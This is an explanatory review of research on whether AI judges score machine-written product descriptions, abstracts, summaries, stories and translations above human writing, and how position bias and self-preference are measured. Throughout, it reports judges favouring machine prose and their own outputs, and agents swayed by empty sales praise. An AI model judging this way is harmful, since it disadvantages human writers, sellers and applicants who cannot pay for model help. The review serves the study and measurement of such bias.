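# Do AI judges rate machine-written text above human-written text, whichever model wrote it?

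## What is the claim, and how is it measured?

A judge is a language model that scores texts or picks the better of two. Judges now evaluate chatbot answers, summaries, school essays and research papers. Machine-text preference is a judge's tendency to score text from any language model above comparable human text, even if the judge is unrelated to the model that wrote it. Several experiments report this preference, while others find none or find a preference for human text. Part of the disagreement is about measurement, since a judge may also pick machine text because it is better, because it came first, or because the judge wrote it.

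Chatbot developers turned to AI judges because human opinions are slow and expensive to collect. LMSYS, a research group that ran a website where visitors compared two chatbots' answers and voted, gave that reason in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) for having GPT-4 grade other chatbots. The group added MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and reported that strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agree with each other. The post listed some known weaknesses of these judges, including a tendency to favor long answers and their own answers. It did not list a tendency to favor machine-written text in general, and the leaderboard could not have revealed one because every answer on it came from a model.

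Schools also have a large volume of writing to assess. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tested several models at grading national exam essays on a scale of 0 to 27. Scientific conferences struggle to find enough reviewers, so they have the same reason to let a model read submissions.

A judge can compare texts in pairs or score them one at a time. In a pairwise comparison, it sees two texts and picks one. Researchers summarise many such picks as a win rate, which is the share of comparisons that a text source wins, usually counting a tie as half a win. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one text and gives it a number. A judge that is generous to every text will give high pointwise scores, but its generosity gives neither text an advantage in a pairwise comparison. The order of the texts can sway a pairwise comparison,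 a problem that pointwise scoring avoids.

### Three preferences that look alike

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own output above that of other models or people. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a lineage, such as GPT, Llama or Qwen. Own-family preference is a judge's tendency to favour text from other models in its family, as when a large Llama model favours text by a small one. Machine-text preference is a judge's tendency to score machine-written text above human-written text, whichever model wrote it.

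The scores below (out of 10) are invented to show where each effect would appear. Developer A has a large and a small model, and developers B and C have one each. All four models and one person answer the same questions. Three of the models then score the answers, and so do some human readers who do not know who wrote each one.

| Judge | A-large's text | A-small's text | B's text | C's text | Human's text |
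|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-large | 8.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 8.0 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 8.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Blind human readers | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

Self-preference shows in the column for A-large's text, where A-large gives its own answers 8.6 and the other two judges give them 8.0. Own-family preference shows in the column for A-small's text, which A-large rates 7.4 and the two unrelated judges rate 7.0. A test for machine-text preference must exclude every cell where judge and author are related. Judge C, for instance, gives the texts of A-large, A-small and B an average of 7.7 and the human's text 6.0, a gap of 1.7 points. The blind readers give the same three models an average of 6.7 and the human 6.5, a gap of only 0.2.

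A comparison along a row, which checks whether a judge supports its own family more than the others, can be a badly misleading measure of favouritism. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 pairwise judgments from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), and no judge saw its own output. Along the rows, Qwen looked heavily biased, supporting its own family 16 points more than the rest, while Yi looked neutral. But Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, and the row figures had a 0.95 correlation with writing ability. Down the columns, which compare judges on the same family's answers, the Qwen judge backed Qwen's answers 62.0% of the time, against 54.4% for the other judges. The Yi judge backed Yi's 49.7% of the time, against 42.1%. The lift is 7.6 points for both families, and it ranges from 3.4 to 8.4 across all four.

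Self-preference and own-family preference need not occur together either. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated them separately while controlling for answer quality. Claude and GPT judges tended to favour answers from models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

The column comparison also appears as a formula in Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models to give writers feedback on stories, and had three large judges, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, choose between pieces of feedback, many of them by smaller models of the same families. For a family $G$,

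$$\Delta(G) = WR(J_{\text{same}}, G) - \text{avg}\big(WR(J_{\text{others}}, G)\big)$$

where $WR(J, G)$ is the win rate that judge $J$ gives to text from $G$. The paper calls this self-preference, but since judge and author are different models of one lineage, what it measures is own-family preference. The result was +3.80 percentage points for Gemma, +2.63 for Llama and −2.78 for Qwen, whose judge was harder on its relatives than the other judges were.

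This formula cannot detect a preference that all judges share. Suppose that the win rate a judge gives to family $G$ has three parts: the quality of the text $q$, a bonus $s$ that every judge gives to machine text, and a bonus $f$ that only a related judge gives. Then

$$\Delta(G) = (q + s + f) - (q + s) = f$$

and $s$ drops out, whether it is zero or forty points. In the story-feedback study $s$ could not even have reached the win rates, because models wrote both texts in every pair and the bonus would have helped each side equally. A value of $\Delta$ near zero is therefore compatible with a strong machine-text preference. The same limit applies to the majority vote by which Stahl and colleagues settled each comparison. A judge panel (several judges, often from different families, with their verdicts combined) dilutes one family's quirks, but not a taste that every member has.

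Finding $s$ takes human text. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five models describe products, papers and films, and had the same five choose between each description and a human one. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, took the resulting judge-by-author tables apart with the model

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the share of trials in which judge $j$ chose author $i$'s text over the human text, $\mu$ is the overall level, $a_i$ is the appeal of that author's text to every judge, $b_j$ is that judge's general lean towards machine text, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The term $\gamma$ applies only when a judge evaluates its own text ($i = j$). It is estimated at 1.9 percentage points over all three datasets, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so these data contain no detectable self-preference. The other terms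 absorb both any preference the judges share and any real superiority of the machine text, so the model cannot separate the two. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands; the underlying counts are public.

### Comparing judges with people

A win rate above 50% doesn't by itself show bias, because the machine text may be better. Studies of self-preference have the same problem. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses it by counting only the part of a judge's score for its own answers that exceeds a "gold" judgment, a reference verdict that stands in for true quality. Studies of machine text in general usually use a group of people as the reference. Laurito and colleagues gave human readers the same kind of pairs without telling them which text came from a model. They treated the rate at which readers chose the machine text as a plausible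 upper limit on how much of the AI judges' preference quality could explain.

The judge-human gap is how much more often a judge picks the machine text than blind human readers do. For product descriptions written by GPT-4, the judges chose the machine text 89% of the time and people 36%, a gap of 53 points. For film summaries written by GPT-3.5, the judges chose it 56% of the time and people 57%, so the judges did not favour it more than people did. The human readers were only 13 research assistants, six for each dataset. Using the gap to measure bias also assumes that people notice whatever merits the judges detect, which is plausible for an advertisement but less obviously so for a technical abstract.

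Pointwise scores also need to be adjusted for the grader's general leniency or severity. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the AI grader gave handwritten university exams 0.68 marks out of 20 more than the human grader did. Students wrote those exams, so the gap was not a preference for machine text, but the same gap on machine-written answers would have looked like one. In *Machine-Assisted Grading*, by contrast, both Gemini models graded 9th-grade essays more harshly than the human graders did, though not 12th-grade essays.

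The difference of differences takes such habits out. It is how much a machine grader exceeds human graders on machine texts, minus the same excess on human texts. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, supply all four numbers it needs. They took 100 human stories from a Reddit forum and 100 stories by five models, and had people and one open-source judge rate them blind on eleven qualities, with 5 as the top mark. For novelty the means were:

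| | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 3.03 | 3.18 |
| Judge | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Judge's excess | 1.17 | 1.72 |

The judge's scores were generous by 1.72 points for machine-written stories and 1.17 points for human-written ones, a difference of 0.55 points. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but each of the five models wrote only 20 of the 100 machine-written stories, so at least 80 were not the judge's own.

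The measure fails when scores hit the top of the scale. On creativity, the same judge gave every machine story a 5 and the human stories an average of 4.90, while people gave averages of 3.27 and 3.16. The judge scored the machine stories 1.73 points higher than people did and the human stories 1.74 points higher, so the difference of differences is roughly zero. This is weak evidence of fairness, because the judge could not have scored the machine stories any higher.

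Many studies report only half of the scores needed to test the claim. *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) compared professional raters with e-rater, an older scoring engine that relies on features such as grammar errors and word length. For GPT-4o's essays, the raters averaged 4.67 out of 6 and e-rater averaged 5.32. The study doesn't compare these with scores for student essays, so the 0.65-point gap could in principle mean that e-rater is more lenient with all essays, whoever wrote them. Zhong and colleagues argue against this, citing earlier work in which e-rater agreed well with human scores on human-written essays.

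### Position bias and the masking problem

Position bias is a judge's tendency to pick a text because it comes first or second. It varies widely between judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first text's win rate strayed from 50% and found a gap of 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. A judge can also favour the second text. In *BayesJudge* (2026), a test on summaries, position affected Claude Haiku 4.5's choice on 908 items. In both orders, it picked the second text on 794 of these items and the first text on one.

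If an experimenter always put the machine text first, a judge that tends to pick the first text would appear to prefer machine writing. Experimenters therefore present each pair twice, once in each order, and average the results. A judge that always picks the first text then picks the machine text exactly 50% of the time. Averaging removes the false preference, but it also makes such a judge's real preferences look smaller.

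Laurito and colleagues give an example. A judge takes the first text 80% of the time whatever it contains, and in the remaining 20% of cases it picks the machine text nine times in ten. When the machine text comes first, the judge picks it in 80% + 18% = 98% of trials. When it comes second, the judge picks it in only 18%. The average is 58%, which looks like a mild lean, although the judge chose the machine text 90% of the time whenever content decided the matter. In general, if position decides a share $k$ of the trials and the judge's preference in the rest is $p$, the observed figure is

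$$0.5k + (1-k)p$$

so the more a judge follows position, the closer its result sits to 50%.

The order in which the texts are shown has a large effect in real data. Among the runs for which Żatuchin could recover positions, order decided 72% of the choices that Llama 3.1 70B made about its own product descriptions, against 26% for descriptions by other models. Llama chose its own text 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time on items where it gave the same verdict in both orders.

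Awuni and colleagues found that swapping the order of the texts changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and they show that indecision alone cannot explain such a high figure. If a judge picks its preferred text with probability $p$, independently each time, the winner changes with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. Their Gemma judge changed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, so it must have been following position much of the time. A pair whose winner changes counts as a tie, so any real preference in it is lost. Keeping only the stable pairs raised the average own-family lift from 6.7 points to 21.1. They do not treat the larger number as a correction, because stable pairs are a selected group and some judges supply far more of them than others. Similarly, a result of 58% should not be read as a hidden 90%, because the judge may well have had little preference on the pairs that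 position decided.

So when judges see each pair in both orders, position bias mostly hides a preference for machine text and is unlikely to create one. The results of *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) are consistent with this. Its judges preferred machine summaries to human ones whether they tended to pick the first text or the last, even when the machine summaries came from models with only a billion parameters.

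## Do models favour goods, papers and films described by another model?

When people ask a chatbot which kettle to buy or which papers to read first, its answer rests largely on written descriptions of the options. Laurito and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on who wrote those descriptions. They adapted the design from research on job discrimination, particularly a Swedish experiment in which employers received identical applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. In the AI version, the product, paper or film stays the same and the description's author changes. The judge isn't told who wrote each description, so any influence the author has must come through the writing itself.

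### The three experiments

The first experiment used 109 products from an e-commerce site. GPT-4 reduced each seller's description to a list of features and left out the promotional language. A model then wrote a new description from the product's title and this list, without seeing the seller's text. The judge read both descriptions and recommended one product to a client. Both descriptions were of the same product, and the prompt required the judge to choose even if the products seemed functionally identical.

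For the second experiment, models read 100 scientific papers with the abstracts removed and wrote new ones. Their first attempts ran to two or three times the length of the originals, so Laurito and colleagues added a request to match the human word count, which brought the lengths roughly into line. The judge had to decide which of two papers belonged in a literature review with room for only one. (In the stored data Żatuchin found 93 papers in each run, not 100.)

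The third experiment used 250 film plots from Wikipedia. The writing model received only the title and year of a film released before 2013, so it had to recall the plot from its training. The judge recommended one film for purchase. This is the least controlled of the three comparisons, because two summaries of the same film could differ in content as well as style.

Five models served as both writers and judges: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and replied in free text, and a second query extracted its choice. Replies without a clear choice did not count. Human readers made the same kind of choice, but only for texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they could also say they had no preference.

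The table gives the share of choices that went to the machine text.

| Text | Human readers | Judges | Judge-human gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, by GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 points |
| Products, by GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 points |
| Abstracts, by GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 points |
| Abstracts, by GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 points |
| Films, by GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| Films, by GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 point |

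People and AI judges clearly disagreed only about products, where people preferred the seller's description and the judges preferred the machine's. For films and GPT-4's abstracts, people also leaned towards the machine text, and in most cases the judges leaned further.

### Judges unrelated to the writer

The averages in the judges' column include self-judgments. When GPT-4 is the writer, one of the five judges is GPT-4 and another is GPT-3.5, from the same developer. This matters little for products, where Żatuchin reports that each of the five judges chose GPT-4's descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. If the published 89% is a plain average, the three unrelated judges must have averaged at least 85%, even if both OpenAI models were at 95%.

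Across all five writers, judges chose other models' product descriptions 77.5% of the time and their own 78.8%. For abstracts, they chose other models' 61.5% of the time and their own 60.5%. The difference was larger for films, at 62.0% for other models' and 67.4% for their own, but it was not statistically significant in Żatuchin's test. The averages for other models include the two GPT models judging each other, but these two rated each other's texts slightly lower than their general preferences would predict.

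An early version of the paper, from 2024, has a wider range of judges. In it Laurito and colleagues used only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as writers and added six judges from other families. These are the rates at which each judge chose the machine text:

| Judge | Products, by GPT-4 | Abstracts, by GPT-4 | Products, by GPT-3.5 | Abstracts, by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 95% | 82% | 79% | 67% |
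| Llama 3 70B | 89% | 82% | 64% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84% | 73% | 70% | 55% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83% | 79% | 64% | 64% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 84% | 71% | 67% | 61% |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | 53% | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 88% | 77% | 62% | 60% |

Excluding the smallest Qwen model, the unrelated judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions 87% of the time on average, compared with 88% for GPT-4 itself. For GPT-4's abstracts, both figures were 77%. Mixtral chose GPT-4's writing more often than GPT-4 did.

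The smallest Qwen model's choices were close to chance throughout. It may have had no preference, or it may have been too weak to compare the texts. Laurito and colleagues dropped several other models, including Phi 2 and Gemma 2B, most of them because more than 80% of their replies contained no valid choice.

The preference extends across model families, but its strength varies more with the model that wrote the text than with the model that judged it. Every judge except the smallest Qwen liked GPT-4's texts much more than GPT-3.5's, and some of them barely preferred GPT-3.5's abstracts to the human ones. In the published version, too, Mixtral's product descriptions had only a slight advantage on average.

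### How reliable is the human comparison?

Laurito and colleagues recruited their 13 human readers through an online job board and describe this part of the work as preliminary. Each dataset had six readers of equal weight, so replacing one could move the average by up to 17 points. That equals the gap for GPT-4's abstracts, exceeds the gap for films, and is less than a third of the gap for GPT-4's product descriptions.

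Laurito and colleagues also counted people's responses differently from AI judges' responses, at least in the early version of their paper. They left undecided replies out of a judge's total but included them in the readers' total. Readers chose GPT-4's abstract 167 times and the human one 88 times, and had no preference 24 times, so the reported share for GPT-4 is 60% (167 of 279). Leaving out the undecided responses raises it to 65% (167 of 255). The same correction raises the rate at which people chose GPT-3.5's abstracts from 46% to 53%. The published rates probably follow the original rule, since the figure for GPT-3.5's product descriptions is 29% in both versions. If so, the published gaps between judges and people for abstracts are several points too wide.

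Another weakness of the film figures is that one judge's results varied between runs. Żatuchin found three stored runs in which GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries. GPT-3.5 chose the machine text 54%, 66% and 70% of the time, and its invalid replies rose from 22 to 94 to 142 out of 500. The published average uses the last run. Using the first would lower the five judges' average from 70% to about 67%, compared with 58% for people.

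A separate test on people suggests that the panel may have been unusually hard on machine-written advertising. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) had people choose between human and machine advertisements tailored to personality traits such as openness, and the machine advertisements received 51.14% of the clicks. These were different texts with a different purpose, so the result cannot simply replace the panel's. But even if people chose GPT-4's product descriptions over sellers' 51% of the time, the judges' 89% would still be 38 points higher. The gap for products would therefore remain even if the human comparison were far off, while a modest error could eliminate the gaps for abstracts and films.

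### The halo reading and Yu's objections

Both descriptions in a pair are of the same item, and the judge is asked to choose the item, not the better description. Laurito and colleagues argue that a consistent preference for one kind of description is probably a mistake. The judge may be treating the prose style as evidence that the item is better, or it may favour machine text for reasons unrelated to the task. They consider the first explanation more plausible in some cases and compare it to a halo effect, in which one attractive feature improves a person's opinion of everything else.

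This argument is stronger for products than for papers. An abstract is a sample of the paper's own prose, so its style may be fair evidence about the paper. In the early version, Laurito and colleagues called the result for papers inconclusive for this reason, since GPT-4 might write better abstracts. They also allowed that judges might be "superhuman" shoppers who notice merits in a product description that people miss, though they thought this unlikely. In the published version, they count the result for papers as evidence of bias because the judges preferred GPT-4's abstracts more strongly than the human readers did. The panel of readers was small, so the earlier caution seems better justified.

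In a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) raised three objections. First, the experiments may not be about identity, because the texts carried no labels and the judges may have responded to surface regularities of style without recognising an AI author. Second, amateur or crowdsourced human writing may be less polished than machine writing even when its content is equal, so part of the preference may reflect quality. Third, models learn to communicate effectively, and preferring effective writing may be efficient rather than prejudiced.

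Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) largely conceded the first point in *Reply to Yu et al*. They accept a description in terms of style, but regard identity as a useful way to think about the design and its consequences. They think a judge that takes "AI style" as evidence of a better product is still making an error, and that the distinction between style and identity doesn't help the people who lose out.

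Experiments with labels support Yu's doubt that the author's identity explains the preference. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) had AI judges choose between human and machine passages in a test of literary style. Without labels, they picked the machine text almost exactly half the time. They picked it 39.6% of the time when a neutral label correctly called it AI-written, and 62.7% when the label wrongly credited it to a human. Judges who preferred AI authors as such would have picked the machine text more often when it was labelled as AI-written, so some property of the prose is the likelier cause of the product result.

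On quality, Kulveit and colleagues replied that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that researchers put considerable effort into abstracts. That is true in general, but nobody checked who wrote these 109 descriptions. It also does less for the films, since volunteers write Wikipedia's plot summaries, and they write them to inform readers and not to sell anything. The better reply is the human comparison, which they adopted for exactly this reason. Readers who preferred the sellers' descriptions evidently did not find them less polished in any way that mattered to them. The same reply works poorly for GPT-4's abstracts, which the readers liked. (How far quality explains machine-text preference in general is a larger question, and these experiments can't settle it.)

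They answered the third objection by asking whom the writing is effective for. The judges' choices departed from the standard of effective communication with people. Machine text is more effective by definition if the standard is communication with AI judges, and that is the risk the paper set out to describe.

Another, narrower explanation for the product result is that judges like sales language. The main prompt in the early version by Laurito and colleagues asked for an advertising description that would attract buyers. Preliminary trials had shown that this produced overstated copy, so they tested a second prompt that asked only for a product listing and withheld the title. GPT-3.5's advantage shrank by 4 to 10 points with every judge except the smallest Qwen model. GPT-4's advantage mostly held. Mixtral chose GPT-4's plain listings 96% of the time, and the largest drop was Llama 3 70B's,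 from 89% to 79%. Asking for sales copy therefore explains some of the preference for GPT-3.5's text but little of the preference for GPT-4's, although GPT-4 may write promotional copy without being asked.

Later work confirms that sales language can affect such choices. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) studied how AI agents pick tools, such as a weather service, from public listings. All five models in its first study favoured sales copy over a neutral description. In further tests, adding empty praise to a listing worked as well as adding a specification that an agent could check. Praise sometimes led agents to choose tools that could not do the job. Laurito and colleagues could not have observed this, because both of their options were always the same product. Their 89% is the rate at which judges chose the machine-written description when only the descriptions differed, so it does not show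 how much worse a product a judge would accept because a machine wrote its description.

### The gate tax

If AI assistants favour machine prose, anyone who wants to sell a product, win a job or publish a paper through them has a reason to pay for help from a good model. Laurito and colleagues call this cost a "gate tax". People who pay it are making up for a fault in the judge, and people who can't afford the help or don't want it lose opportunities. The burden could also fall unevenly, though the experiments did not test this. The human texts may contain traces of class, ethnicity or nationality that models mark down, and machine prose may do well partly because it lacks them. The penalty would then be largest for people who already face discrimination, who may also have the least access to the best models.

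In their second, more speculative scenario, AI agents trade on their own account, their owners keep the best models to themselves, and the agents increasingly deal with one another. This would put humans as a class at a disadvantage. Economists disagree about whether markets correct such biases. Gary Becker's classic model predicts that perfect competition eventually removes the effect of biased employers, but in later models with imperfect competition or limited rationality, it can persist. Early losses may also compound, since a person who misses one opportunity has less money and fewer contacts for the next.

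The experiments give some evidence that access to the better model matters. GPT-4's product descriptions beat the sellers' 89% of the time and GPT-3.5's did so 66% of the time, so a seller with the weaker model got part of the advantage. But the tax is lower if all judges prefer the same kind of text. As Żatuchin points out, a seller could then use one model-friendly text for every judge instead of a separate version for each company's assistant.

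Yu leaves open whether the remedy should be to correct the judges or to give people better access to writing models. With free access, people wouldn't have to pay for the help. But it wouldn't help those who want to be judged on their own words, and it wouldn't lead judges to give more weight to the product than to the prose describing it.

### Judges released since 2024

All five judges date from 2023 and 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated the three experiments with judges from 2025 or 2026. Żatuchin's analysis appeared in October 2026, but it uses the original data, and he notes that it doesn't cover models released after 2024.

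The closest work with newer models addresses somewhat different questions. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) placed Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as buyers in a mock online shop with eight items per category. A second model then rewrote one item's description, and the buyers repeated the same 200 trials. The rewriting model was given the competitors' market shares and told to appeal to an AI buyer, so any gain in sales would reflect targeted persuasion more than a preference for ordinary machine prose. Xu, Li and Jiang study self-preference, asking whether models used in hiring favour content that resembles their own output.

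Newer judges might behave differently, partly because they may be better at recognising machine authorship. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that a frontier model can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it. A judge that recognises machine text has much the same information as one shown an authorship label, and in the literary test such labels made judges less likely to choose the machine text. It is unknown whether a judge would apply such a penalty unprompted while recommending a product.

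The second is that a related bias has already changed. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) tested whether models trust human experts or algorithms more, first in mid-2024 and again in January 2026 with newer models from the same families. When asked for trust ratings, the newer models rated the algorithm above the human more often than their predecessors had. When they had to choose between the two, they favoured the algorithm less strongly than before, and the preference was statistically borderline. These results show that 18 months of development can change a bias of this kind, and the 89% for GPT-4's product descriptions comes from judges at least 18 months old. The results don't predict which way a preference based on style would move, because the experiments openly identified the human and the algorithm.

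## Do judges score machine-written summaries, translations and stories above human ones?

Some judges favour machine-written summaries, but the largest recent study found that judges and readers both preferred the human ones. A judge can check a summary or a translation against the original, which might weaken any preference for machine writing. When it compares two descriptions of the same product, it has little to go on except the prose.

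### Summaries

An early warning came from Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, who designed a method for grading text with GPT-4. The prompt states the task and the criteria, such as coherence on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4 writes its own list of evaluation steps and then fills in a score. Models tend to return whole numbers, which produces many ties, so the final score is an average of the possible scores $s_i$, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one:

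$$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i$$

The researchers could not get these probabilities from GPT-4, so they estimated them by running each query 20 times. On a standard set of news summaries, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, higher than for any earlier method they compared.

In one test for bias, GPT-4 scored news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5 that people had already compared in pairs. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries the higher average score in all three groups of pairs: those where people preferred the freelancer's summary, those where they preferred GPT-3.5's, and those they rated equal.

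This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The chart of the averages runs only from 3.75 to 4, so no gap exceeded a quarter of a point. The people who compared the summaries also barely agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. With labels that noisy, the three groups were probably much alike, so finding the same result in all three adds little to finding it in one. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also come from the same developer, so a preference for text from the judge's own model family could explain the whole effect. Liu, Iter and colleagues called the study preliminary. They worried mainly that developers would use such scores as a training reward, which would reinforce the models' own habits.

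*Blind to the Human Touch* extends the finding beyond one developer, using nine judges, most with 1 to 12 billion parameters. It took 562 articles with human summaries of about 100 words and asked the models for summaries of the same length. A choice counted only if the judge made it with the two summaries shown in both orders, and the human summary rarely won. For all but one judge, the preference for the machine summary was strongest where it shared the fewest words and short phrases with the human one. When models had only rephrased the human summary and kept its longer phrases, the preference mostly gave way to ties. These results fit a difference in style and a difference in quality equally well, and the experiment had no human readers who could separate the two.

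*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports the contrary result. It compared human reference summaries with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The summaries covered Chinese web novels, research papers rewritten as popular science, groups of news articles, recorded academic talks, and EU laws in 24 languages. Readers and judges each saw all six summaries of a document in random order, without the writers' names. They scored each from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and ranked the six overall.

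The same five models acted as judges, but the main analysis left out each model's verdict on its own summary. Because the five come from different developers, each remaining verdict came from a model unrelated to the summary's writer. The study therefore properly tests whether judges prefer machine text, and they preferred the human summaries. Readers chose the human summary over the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model, and the judges did so in 70% to 95%.

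The judges' higher win rates don't mean that they were kinder to human writing than the readers were. For readers, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues counted each person's ranking separately. For judges, they averaged the rankings first and then checked which summary came out ahead. Averaging removes noise and pushes a win rate away from 50%. If three raters each prefer the human summary with probability $p$, independently of one another, a majority prefers it with probability

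$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

which is 78% when $p$ is 70%. Individual judges may therefore have backed the human summaries no more often than individual readers did, or even less often.

The average scores are a fairer comparison, because averaging doesn't inflate them. On informativeness and faithfulness, readers scored the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the machine ones, and judges scored them 0.24 to 0.53 higher. On coherence, readers scored GPT and Claude 0.13 to 0.25 points above the human writers, while judges scored GPT 0.02 below them and Claude 0.12 above. Readers scored 1,820 documents and judges 11,499, so small differences mean little, but these averages show no sign that judges overrated machine text.

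Restoring the models' verdicts on their own work reduced the human lead everywhere. It left the human summaries ahead on informativeness and faithfulness but reversed the order in three cases. The figures are the human score minus the model's:

| Model and quality | Own verdict excluded | Own verdict included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, coherence | +0.02 | −0.13 |
| GPT, conciseness | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| Gemini, coherence | +0.06 | −0.02 |

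These shifts look small because each model's own verdict is only one of the five being averaged. GPT's verdict on its own coherence moved the average by 0.15 points, so it must have been about 0.75 points more favourable than the average of the other four. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that self-preference shows mainly where the scores are close. By the same arithmetic, though, the largest case was Claude's verdict on its own faithfulness, which was about 1.15 points more favourable than the other judges'. It didn't change which side scored higher because the human lead was too large.

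AI judges don't always favor their own summaries. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own summaries higher than other judges did, while Llama 3.1 70B scored its own lower than they did.

The reference summaries are public and may have been in the models' training data, which is a possible objection to the main result. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues had 81 crowd workers write 120 new summaries without AI help, with up to two hours for each. The human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset. But they report this check as part of the human evaluation, so it doesn't rule out that the AI judges scored the reference summaries higher because they had been trained on them.

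### Stories

A judge has no original to check a story against. The one study of stories with both readers and a judge, by Tutone and colleagues, found a clear preference for machine writing. Its novelty and creativity scores were the earlier example of the difference of differences. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, and the machine stories came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. None of these is a Llama model, so the result can't be self-preference.

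Readers scored the human and machine stories about equally. They gave the machine stories significantly higher marks on only two of the eleven qualities, authenticity (3.50 against 3.27) and elaboration (3.54 against 3.17). The AI judge gave the machine stories significantly higher marks on all eleven, and gave every machine story a perfect 5 on six of them, including fluency, originality and value.

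The table gives the difference of differences for six of the qualities:

| Quality | Machine lead with readers | Machine lead with the judge | Difference of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Fluency | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Flexibility | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Usefulness | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Elaboration | 0.37 | 0.14 | −0.23 |

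The difference is positive for nine of the eleven qualities. The exceptions are elaboration and overall creativity, where the judge's scores for the human stories were already close to the maximum. Usefulness is the only quality on which both sets scored well below the maximum (3.53 and 4.07). It is a questionable measure, because it is defined as how well a story answers its writing prompt, and the judge's instructions have no separate place for that prompt.

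The study's human ratings have problems too. Each story received about 2.2 ratings, and the human and machine stories were written to different prompts. Of the 115 readers, 91% were native Italian speakers, and the site offered every story in English and Italian. The models translated their own stories, but Gemini 3 Pro translated the human ones. Readers who chose Italian therefore rated the human stories in a model's translation, which could have hidden a real difference between the human and machine stories. The study also used only one AI judge, Llama 3.3, so the result may not hold for judges in general.

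### Translations

Some automatic metrics already favoured machine translations of literature over professional ones before language models were used as judges. *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022) compared Google Translate with published translations of novels. Two metrics, BLEU and BLONDE, scored Google's version higher in over 60% of cases, even though the researchers had found mistakes in it. BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict human ratings, scored the professional version higher in 53.6% of cases.

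BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. This formula can't identify machine prose or respond to its style, so something else must explain its scores. One possible explanation is that machine translations are more literal. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project on translation for 1,600 languages, compared metrics with human verdicts by hand and found that the metrics tend to score literal translations higher. They also missed problems of register and of coherence across a paragraph. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) showed that metrics are poor at telling good translations of the same text apart. That weakness alone would make their ranking of a professional translation against a machine one close to random, and higher scores for literal wording would then favour the machine.

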